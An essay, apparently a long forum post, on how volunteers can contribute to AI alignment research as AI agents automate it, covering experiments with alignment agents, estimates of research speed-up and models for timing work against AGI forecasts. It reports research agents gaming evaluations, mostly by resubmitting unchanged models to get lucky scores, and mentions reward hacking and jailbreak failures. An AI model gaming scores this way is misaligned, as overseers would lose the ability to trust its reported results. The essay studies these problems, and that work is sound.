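- giving in to jailbreaks, or to instructions hidden in the data a model processes
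- power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants)
- social bias and privacy violations

For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the scores and tried again. The agents could read one another's results.

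Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one it closed. A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% on a benchmark closed half the gap. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model on one of them. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Then they tried the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on larger models, and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the improvement carried over to these tests.

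Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long costs about $130 in model use, less than the $150 that Chen and colleagues paid a researcher for one hour.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers submitted their ideas without ever seeing a score, while the agents could pick the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. The researchers' 20% is also an average over six people, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a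 direct comparison.

Claude Sonnet 5 also designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The early version reached a score of 65% in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The comparison covered only the same ten failures, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

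AI is already a good substitute for human labour on measurable alignment failures. A volunteer who spends a year of evenings on another training method to reduce sycophancy is competing with agents that cost $4 an hour.

### Research that nobody can score

Many alignment questions have no benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task "crisp" if experts can agree on whether an answer is right, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if they can't. The researchers worry most about fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a weak, safe model reveals about a much stronger one.

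In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions, one about controlling the personas of language models and one about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike what it was built for. Both questions came from unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents, which also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then marked the results as they would a conference submission, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

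The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was much worse. They began with hypotheses close to the authors' own, tested them on tiny datasets, and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways.

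Two papers aren't much evidence, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. In a larger experiment that ended on 12 November, nearly 1,000 AI agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in 12 weeks, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with recent human preprints. They rated the agents' work higher for experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10), but the human work slightly higher for novelty (7.45 against 7.05) and significance. AI judges may well favour work by other AI systems, in which case the scores overstate the agents' lead in rigour and understate the human lead in novelty. People also chose the general directions and had to sort through the output for results that deserved attention.

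### Whether people can trust the results

AI systems that do alignment research could mislead people without intending to. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents built on the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so their studies support one another less than they seem to.

Suppose ten AI-written papers all indicate that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 10%. Another hundred papers built on the same assumption wouldn't lower that chance. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the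 mistake, but a developer who launches a misaligned superintelligence may not get a chance to correct it.

Some agents also cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found that research agents are not yet good enough at locating this kind of cheating, so people can't leave the checking to other agents.

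### How far the speed-up has got

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude leads a task when it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that there is no standard way to measure this and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to rate AI-generated work. The estimate covers all of Anthropic's AI research, not only safety work, which in a sample week in July received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development and about 12% of the part that AI drove.

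The share of tasks AI does is a different measure from how much it speeds up research. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In November, METR's researchers put the speed-up at about twofold. A twofold speed-up in alignment research would cut the volunteer's 14 minutes to seven, and a hundredfold speed-up would take between five and six more doublings. Those doublings could happen quickly. Mowshowitz, in *AI #193*, quotes Anthropic's revised filing for investors, in which the company warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

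Human checking may limit how much AI speeds up alignment research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic because Claude writes so much code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a tenth of alignment research is checking that only people can do, and AI does the rest a hundred times faster. The research as a whole then goes only about nine times faster, and checking takes up more than 90% of the time. If everyone in today's field of 1,100 people moves to checking, a volunteer who does 60 productive hours of it still brings the end of the research about 14 minutes closer.

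### Unfinished research as instructions for AI

Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025) that research people can't finish in time might still be worth starting. Once AI systems are capable researchers, someone will have to decide what they work on. People can ask the systems to continue a theory that has already been partly developed. Without one, they must rely more on the systems' judgement about what is worth studying.

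Nesov is thinking mainly of theoretical work, such as agent foundations, which might take people decades to make useful. His argument also applies if superintelligence comes early, because a five-year project can be useful after one year if its notes are clear enough for an AI system to continue the work.

One reader agreed that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but guessed that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. The same hours could go into monitoring current systems or into policy. A mistaken theory might also send AI researchers in the wrong direction. The reader also suspected some motivated reasoning, since theorists like arguments for continuing to do theory. Another reader objected that the AI systems taking over the research may be misaligned, in which case good notes won't help much.

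Readers also disagreed about who would use the notes. One thought that company leaders would decide what their AI workforce studies and would ignore theories they don't respect. Another replied that outsiders can give their own research problems to publicly available models, as they do now. But once research is automated, companies might keep most of their computing power for themselves or stop selling access to their best models. If progress is fast enough, even a 90-day-old model could be far behind the newest ones.

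An experiment by Chen and colleagues provides only weak evidence against Nesov's claim. They started 30 runs from an experienced researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. The evidence is weak because the problems had scores, so the agents could find out for themselves which ideas worked, and because the researchers had spent at most eight hours on each idea.

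Both groups had also read the same survey of human research, which may have been more useful than any single idea. In one run on sycophancy without the survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though a difference between single runs could be chance. With the survey, 98% of the methods they tried for sycophancy relied on one published technique. Existing research evidently influences what agents try strongly, which supports Nesov's view but also makes the worry about mistaken theories more serious.

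The amount of detail people give AI researchers probably matters a great deal. Li and colleagues asked an agent to build benchmarks that would be difficult for other research agents. When the agent chose the subject itself, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, so the benchmark was too easy to reveal much. When the agent was given a one-sentence instruction to test whether authors' replies resolve their reviewers' criticisms, the score was 83. With a detailed specification and selected source material, it fell to 66. For a second benchmark, about recognising research ideas that have already failed, the scores were 91 and 84. Each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the specification from that of the sources. Still, a volunteer who hopes to guide later AI researchers should probably describe a promising idea in detail rather than just name it.

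### Work that keeps its value

A contribution that improves everyone else's work can keep its value when the field speeds up. If a better benchmark makes 1% of the field's work twice as useful for a year, the field finishes almost four days sooner, whether it works at today's rate or a hundred times faster.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects AI to take over experiments before conceptual work, which includes deciding what to measure. He therefore gives more priority to work that complements automated experiments, such as specifying better measures for AI agents to optimize. The results from Chen and colleagues support this. When their agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other situations. New or very rare failures have no benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Someone who turns a few examples of a new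 failure into a reliable test could set off hundreds of automated attempts to fix it.

Checking also remains valuable for as long as AI can't do it reliably. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), about AI agents that design computer protocols, gives human researchers similar responsibilities: defining meaningful problems, examining the evidence independently and contributing new concepts. This is an opinion from another field, not an experimental result, but the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found support it.

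Finally, people need some results before they can hand alignment research over to AI systems. To trust safety research written by AI, they need to know how often reviewers miss its errors, and they can't safely rely on the same AI systems for the answer. This work is due earlier than most because people need it when the handover begins, which may be well before superintelligence arrives.

### Whether volunteers can do this work

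David Africa, one of the researchers who marked the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues, thinks the field should stop funding people to implement ideas and instead invest in senior researchers with good judgement. If he is right, beginners lose the most, because many of them learn by implementing other people's ideas. Posing a good problem usually takes experience that they don't have yet.

Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments that need non-experts. In one, beginners judge AI work that only an expert can easily mark, and researchers measure which kinds of help bring the beginners closest to the expert's answer. This imitates the position everyone will be in when supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. In another, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team uses AI assistance to look for the errors. Volunteers could take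 part in such experiments or run small ones.

Volunteers may also know things that alignment researchers don't. Li and colleagues' benchmark on failed ideas, for example, draws on medical treatments that later trials overturned. A nurse or a medical statistician might notice a bad question in the benchmark that a programmer would miss.

Volunteers can also afford some of the new tools. Anthropic released the software from the study by Chen and colleagues, and a full run with five agents costs up to $960 in model use, plus the cost of computing for training. A volunteer could contribute a new benchmark for such a run, or check the winning methods for damage that the original tests didn't cover.

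AI tools will make volunteers more productive too. If the tools multiply a volunteer's output by v and the whole field's rate of work by f, the volunteer's saving of 14 minutes becomes 14 × v/f minutes. The saving stays at 14 minutes if both are 100, but falls to 3.5 minutes if the field speeds up twentyfold and the volunteer only fivefold.

AI agents may at first help some volunteers more than they help professionals. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could repair broken computing environments and run long experiments, tasks that used to stop many beginners. However, companies can run far more agents than volunteers can. The $400 of computing that Apart provides to a hackathon team would buy about 100 agent-hours at the price Chen and colleagues give. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August. If 12% of them worked on safety, matching safety's share of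 the computing for AI-driven research, they would do 100 agent-hours of work in 100 seconds.

Volunteers will therefore probably fall behind in how much research they produce. How much AI tools improve their judgement is harder to predict, and the experiments that Bowkis and colleagues propose could help measure it. A volunteer who uses agents mainly to write more papers adds to the machine-written submissions that reviewers already struggle with. Using the same agents to rerun published experiments, and reading the results carefully, would reduce some of the reviewers' work.

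## Deciding what to contribute, and when

A volunteer can do research this year or spend the same hours on something that leads to more research later, such as studying mathematics, teaching a course or helping a local group find members. The better choice depends on how much time is left, what the volunteer is good at and what everyone else is doing.

### Research now or later

In 2014 Toby Ord wrote an essay for the Global Priorities Project on when to work on existential risks. The reason he gave for waiting was "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may find that a different risk was more serious, that regulation would have worked better, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research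 done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

Other kinds of work are more valuable the earlier they happen. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, changing course early wastes less effort. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. A movement's growth compounds, so Ord guessed that an early hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later. However, a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Research whose steps must follow one another also needs an early start, but Ord was least certain about this, and his examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

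He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on direction, training and growth, and leave most of the specific research until later. Experts at the time gave 2040 or 2050 as the median date for roughly human-level AI, so he expected to have 25 to 35 years.

Those ten years have passed, and Ord's median is now 2038. Researchers also have a much better idea than in 2014 of what superintelligence might look like, because if it arrives soon it will probably resemble the models they already have. The same reasoning now supports much more direct research than it did then. When the Effective Altruism Forum featured the essay again after 12 years, it asked readers whether the community should have put more into funding, influence and growth in the meantime. One reader thought the community still lacked the talent and power the problem demands, and had repeatedly taken people and money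 from projects that were growing well.

Ord made an exception for early research that gives a subject academic standing or helps people decide what to do next. A volunteer who checks a surprising result helps with that decision.

### What a year's delay costs

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, quantified the effect of delay when it compared programmes for training researchers. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) describes its model, which measures results in quality-adjusted research years. One such year equals 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability who is at the peak of their career and stays in AI. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. CAIS scales other work up or down, counting a professor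 as ten scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of one.

In the simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates who would otherwise have worked on irrelevant topics. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who works from year 2 to year 60. The expected gain is 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 research years per student, and 11.6 for the programme.

CAIS then discounts research by 20% for each year of delay. At that rate, one research year now is worth 1/0.8⁸, or about six, research years done eight years from now. The discount reduces the ten undergraduates' 58-year careers to the equivalent of 2.9 years, and the programme's 11.6 research years to about 0.6.

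The table applies the discount to real programmes, along with allowances for lower productivity early in a career and for people who leave AI.

| Programme | Research years per $1 million, before these adjustments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days, for high-school students) | 340 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | 2,800 | 140 |
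| Research stipends for undergraduates | 18,000 | 340 |

The student group loses the least because some of its members are doctoral students, who will do research soon. It ranks best of the four when the discount rate is very high and ties for last when the rate is very low. Someone who expects superintelligence soon should therefore prefer to teach people who are nearly ready to contribute.

Both the size and the sign of the 20% are judgements. CAIS argues that early research matters more because new subfields grow exponentially. If interpretability had begun a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers. Ord's argument about nearsightedness, that it is hard to tell far in advance which work will help, favours later research. If research became ten times as valuable over 25 years, its value would rise by about 10% a year.

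Both can be right about different work. CAIS's reason applies to research that starts a subfield and attracts people to it, which Ord called growth. It applies much less to another paper on a well-studied topic like sycophancy. For ordinary research, the main risk of delay is that superintelligence arrives first.

A volunteer can use the discount to decide whether to study first. At 20% a year, spending a year studying before doing any research is worthwhile only if it makes the volunteer at least 25% more productive from then on. At 30%, which CAIS also finds plausible, the gain would have to be at least 43%. A complete beginner could easily manage either, but a professional programmer who already knows the tools might not.

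CAIS calls its inputs "first-pass guesses" and says it filled in most of them after a short moment of thought. Switching between two plausible opinions about which topics are relevant can change a programme's result a thousandfold. One reader looked for the source of an assumption that some researchers are ten times as able as average, and found that every ability setting in the published code was set to 1.

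### A schedule for a very large funder

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) examines how quickly a funder should spend money meant for reducing AI risk. In its model, one funder controls all of this money and divides it each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings that earn interest.

Research and influence add up to what Cook and Corlouer call preparedness. The chance that AI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so the first efforts achieve little, later ones achieve a lot, and the last ones achieve little again. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive and wants the spending plan that maximises

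U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t, Q(t) is the chance of success if it arrives then, and d is a 2% yearly discount, mainly for other catastrophes. The table gives the average share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
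|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3%. Compared with a steady 4%, spending at the best rate would have raised U by up to 39%, but by less than 2% in the hard 2050 case.

A harder problem means the funder should spend more now at one end of the table and less now at the other. If arrival is near, the funder has no time to save and must spend heavily to have any chance. If arrival is far off, spending now on a hard problem makes little progress because the S-curve starts out flat, so the funder should save until it has enough money to reach the steep part.

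The results depend on about 40 settings. Cook thought about each of his estimates for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The model assumes that savings are safe, but more than half of the $32 billion he counted as the effective altruism movement's wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune vanished a few weeks later when his exchange FTX collapsed.

Even if the model's settings were perfect, a volunteer couldn't use its percentages to decide how to divide their hours. The model's funder spreads spending over many years partly because spending a lot at once is inefficient, since doubling a year's research budget makes research grow only 1.23 times as fast. A volunteer's 200 hours are far too few to cause such diminishing returns. Cook and Corlouer also say that their model handles research by outsiders poorly, and from a volunteer's position, other people do almost all the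 research.

The biggest difference between labour and money is that nobody can save hours. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents an earlier spending model, in which the best spending rate peaks at 3–5% a year. When a reader asked how the model would apply to labour, the reply was that a person who does nothing this year has no extra hours next year. The closest equivalent to saving is "capacity-building", which means using some people's time to recruit or train others.

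Suppose an hour of teaching now leads to 1.2 hours of research a year later, a 20% return. On Ord's broad distribution, which has a median of 12 years, the chance that superintelligence arrives within a year is about 1%, so the hour of teaching is worth 1.19 hours of research on average. On the fast distribution, which has a median of two years, that chance is 26%, and the hour is worth only 0.89. Teaching therefore beats research only while its yearly return is slightly higher than the chance that superintelligence arrives within the year.

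This rule can have strange consequences when the return is high and arrival seems distant. With a 20% return and a median of 2050, the labour version of the earlier model puts everyone into capacity-building until 2050 and starts research only then, when there is a 50% chance that AGI has already arrived. A reader commenting on the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* noticed that it also starts the greatest effort after the most likely arrival date, and wondered whether this was a "reductio against the model". The pattern follows from assuming that growth continues, so it is a poor guide if growth slows or if a movement that does no research stops attracting researchers, as Ord expected.

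One idea does apply to volunteers. Cook and Corlouer allow for a "fire alarm", a period just before superintelligence arrives when the funder knows it is coming. Being able to spend 10% of the money during a six-month warning raises U by 36%. A volunteer could prepare by saving enough to take a few months off from their job, provided someone would have useful work for them.

### Quick research, teaching or theory

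The following example puts the considerations together. All its numbers are invented.

In a hypothetical example, superintelligence arrives in 2, 8 or 20 years. The field will have done 5 times as much work by year 8 as by year 2, and 20 times as much by year 20. A volunteer can either do a quick research project or teach a course. The project produces 1 unit of useful research whatever the arrival date. The course's students will have produced nothing by year 2, 5 units by year 8 and 20 units by year 20.

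With logarithmic returns, each option is worth its yield divided by the field's total work.

| Option | 2 years | 8 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick research | 1/1 = 1 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| Teaching | 0/1 = 0 | 5/5 = 1 | 20/20 = 1 |

If p is the chance of the two-year case and the two later dates are equally likely, quick research is worth p + 0.125(1 − p) on average, and teaching is worth 1 − p. The two options are equal when p = 0.875/1.875, or about 47%, and teaching is better when p is lower.

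Dividing by total work affects the result a great deal. If returns didn't diminish and a unit of research were worth the same in every case, teaching would remain the better choice until p reached 92%.

Another option is a slow theoretical project that produces nothing for more than eight years but 30 units by year 20. Its values for the three arrival dates are 0, 0 and 30/20 = 1.5. It is never better than teaching when the two later dates are equally likely, but it is better when the 20-year date is more than twice as likely as the eight-year one.

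All three options can be compared using the forecasts discussed earlier by treating arrival within four years as the two-year case, arrival in 4 to 13 years as the eight-year case, and later arrival as the 20-year case.

| Distribution | Quick research | Teaching | Slow theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (median 2 years) | **0.71** | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Broad (median 12 years) | 0.25 | **0.85** | 0.72 |
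| Slow (median 19 years) | 0.16 | 0.93 | **0.96** |
| Equal weight | 0.38 | **0.70** | 0.62 |

Each option is best on one of the distributions, and teaching is best for someone who can't choose between the distributions. But a small change would put theory ahead. If AI systems could continue the unfinished theory, as *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* suggests, and this made it worth two units after eight years, theory's value on the broad distribution would rise to 0.87, slightly above teaching's.

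The yield from teaching is the least reliable number in the example. Some of the students would have learned the subject elsewhere, and some will never do research. A few might speed up AI instead, which would reduce the yield further. The next table multiplies the yield by a constant and again treats the later dates as equally likely.

| Yield from teaching, compared with the example | Teaching is better if the chance of the two-year case is below |
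|---|---|
| Twice as high | 65% |
| The same | 47% |
| Half | 27% |
| A quarter | 11% |
| An eighth | never |

If 60% of the students would have done the same research without the course, the yield falls to 40% of the original, and the threshold drops to 22%. For many people, finding out whether a course changes what its students do would be more useful than another forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

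A volunteer can also choose experienced engineers as students. If they produce 0.3 units before the two years are up and the later yields stay the same, the threshold rises from 47% to 56%. People also learn by doing research. If the practice raises a volunteer's own yield to two units by year eight and four by year 20, quick research becomes more attractive and the threshold falls to 41%.

### One volunteer and a hundred

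People's abilities differ, so two volunteers with the same forecast can have good reason to do different things. Suppose both put the chance of the two-year case at 40%. One teaches twice as well as the example assumes, which puts the threshold at 65%, so that volunteer should teach. The other teaches half as well as assumed, which puts the threshold at 27%, so that volunteer should do research.

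*Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* similarly compares rushing into technical research with staying in school, and calls the comparison "aptitude-adjusted expected value". It assigns rushing only five units of impact even if superintelligence comes soon, because a beginner starts behind and competes with people who have other strengths.

A community shouldn't put everyone on the option that is best for one more person. A hundred new teachers would soon run short of good students, and if nobody did quick research, the community would contribute nothing in the two-year case. When that case has a 40% chance, the example gives a value of 0.60 for one person teaching and 0.475 for one person doing research. Suppose each doubling of the number of people in a role is worth that role's value. The best way to divide 100 volunteers is then in proportion to the two values, with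 56 teaching and 44 doing research.

If the chance of the two-year case rises to 50%, the best split changes to 47 teachers and 53 researchers. That rise reverses the best choice for a lone volunteer but moves only nine people out of a hundred. This is why Ord thinks uncertainty about dates matters even more for the whole portfolio of work than for one person's contribution.

An individual doesn't have to copy the portfolio, because the community can stay balanced if different people specialise. Someone who spends 56% of their evenings teaching and 44% on research may never get good at either. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* recommends specialising. (In mathematics, "argmax" means the input that gives the largest output, here the arrival date for which someone's work would do the most good.) A single volunteer also has little reason to hedge. Hedging protects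 against losing everything, but one person's work changes the world's chances by a few in a million at most, so only the average outcome matters.

A newcomer's best choice therefore depends on what others have already chosen. If 80 of the 100 volunteers teach and 20 do research, the next researcher adds about three times as much as the next teacher. In practice nobody knows the split, and experts disagree about which way even the paid field leans. Ord thinks professionals already hedge strongly against early arrival, which would make slower work neglected. A reader replied that too much of their effort goes into trying to solve alignment, so the balance between kinds of work may matter as much as the balance between preparing for early and late arrival.

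Specialising also makes it easy to pick the arrival date that suits one's plans. A commenter on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* often hears people say that they are doing a doctorate because they would have no impact if AI came soon. The commenter thinks these people underestimate what they could do in that case, especially outside research, in areas such as governance or outreach. A student can test this by identifying the best three-month project available to them before concluding that they would have no impact.

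Some work is useful for several possible arrival dates. Forethought points out that people who prepare for an early arrival also form a research community, which can turn to other problems if superintelligence comes later.

### When a better forecast would help

A better forecast helps a volunteer only if it could change what they do. In the example with three options, a volunteer who gives the three distributions equal weight should teach, for an expected value of 0.70. If they could find out which distribution was right, they would choose research, teaching or theory accordingly and average 0.84, which is 19% more. Nearly all of the gain comes from finding out that the fast distribution is right. Learning which distribution is right would be worth up to 16% of their time, or about 32 hours out of 200.

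Reading won't settle the question that completely. If the remaining probability is split evenly between the broad and slow distributions, the volunteer should switch to quick research only once they are about 64% confident in the fast one. Going from 33% to 50% would feel like a big change of mind but wouldn't alter the decision.

Choosing wrongly near the threshold also does little harm. In the version with two options and equally likely later dates, someone who teaches when the chance of the two-year case is 50% achieves about a ninth less than they would have through research. At 80%, they achieve three quarters less. The pattern was the same in an extension of the funder's spending model. A funder nearly certain of the wrong timelines gained roughly 20–40% by correcting the mistake, but one who shifted their odds by less than ten percentage points gained almost nothing.

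johnswentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, makes a stronger claim about alignment researchers. He estimates that it would take at most 18 months to implement, test and deploy the field's best current idea. If superintelligence is further away than that, researchers should look for better ideas, whether they have ten years or a hundred. Training new people takes longer to pay off, so there the dates matter up to about five years.

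One reader, Daniel Paleka, objected that the date is closely linked to whether the first dangerous models will resemble today's. That affects the choice of topic, since interpretability methods for transformers, the design behind current language models, might fail completely on a different design. johnswentworth agreed that the design matters but thought people should study that question directly. Adam Jermyn replied that the date and the design can't be fully separated. For example, if the world lost the ability to make chips, AGI would take longer, and researchers would have more time to invent a different design.

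Another reader, jacob_cannell, thought that ten years was already short enough to change people's plans. He argued that scientists make the early contributions to a breakthrough before engineers make the last ones. The principles of aerodynamics were decades old when the Wright brothers experimented with flyers. If AGI is less than ten years away, he reasoned, most of the basic theory behind it already exists, and it is probably unwise to start a research career that will produce nothing in its first five years.

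*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research* accepts most of johnswentworth's premises but puts the chance of explosive AI self-improvement within five years at about 5%, and concludes that mentoring and long serial projects are worth less. But a 5% chance of being too late is a weak reason to change plans, because it lowers a five-year project's expected value by only about 5%, or somewhat more if early arrival makes each hour of work matter more.

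The more important change since 2022 is in the forecasts. johnswentworth noted then that most forecasters were very confident nothing would happen within 18 months. The fast distribution now gives a 40% chance of arrival within 18 months and a 71% chance within five years, while Ord's broad distribution gives 3% and 21%. So experts now disagree about the period in which johnswentworth argued timelines should affect decisions. But he agreed that the 18 months would shrink if ideas could be implemented faster, and AI agents can already do much of the engineering.

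*Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated*, written by someone who worked on AI policy at OpenAI, makes a similar argument about policy. Better risk assessment, serious regulation and basic safety research are worth pursuing on any reasonable forecast, so finer forecasts wouldn't change much. Carl Shulman replied that they would matter for projects that are very expensive or slow. If AGI is twice as likely within the next ten years, it is worth spending twice as much on a measure that helps only if AGI arrives by then, which can decide whether to fund the measure at all. A technology that needs 30 years to have an effect loses more than half its value if the median arrival date is 20 years away.

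Volunteers rarely face the first kind of decision, but starting a doctorate or changing careers is a smaller version of the second. Someone choosing between two three-month projects can ignore the forecasts and ask who would use the results. A person considering five years of study has good reason to spend a weekend reading the forecasts first, and then to reconsider the plan each year.
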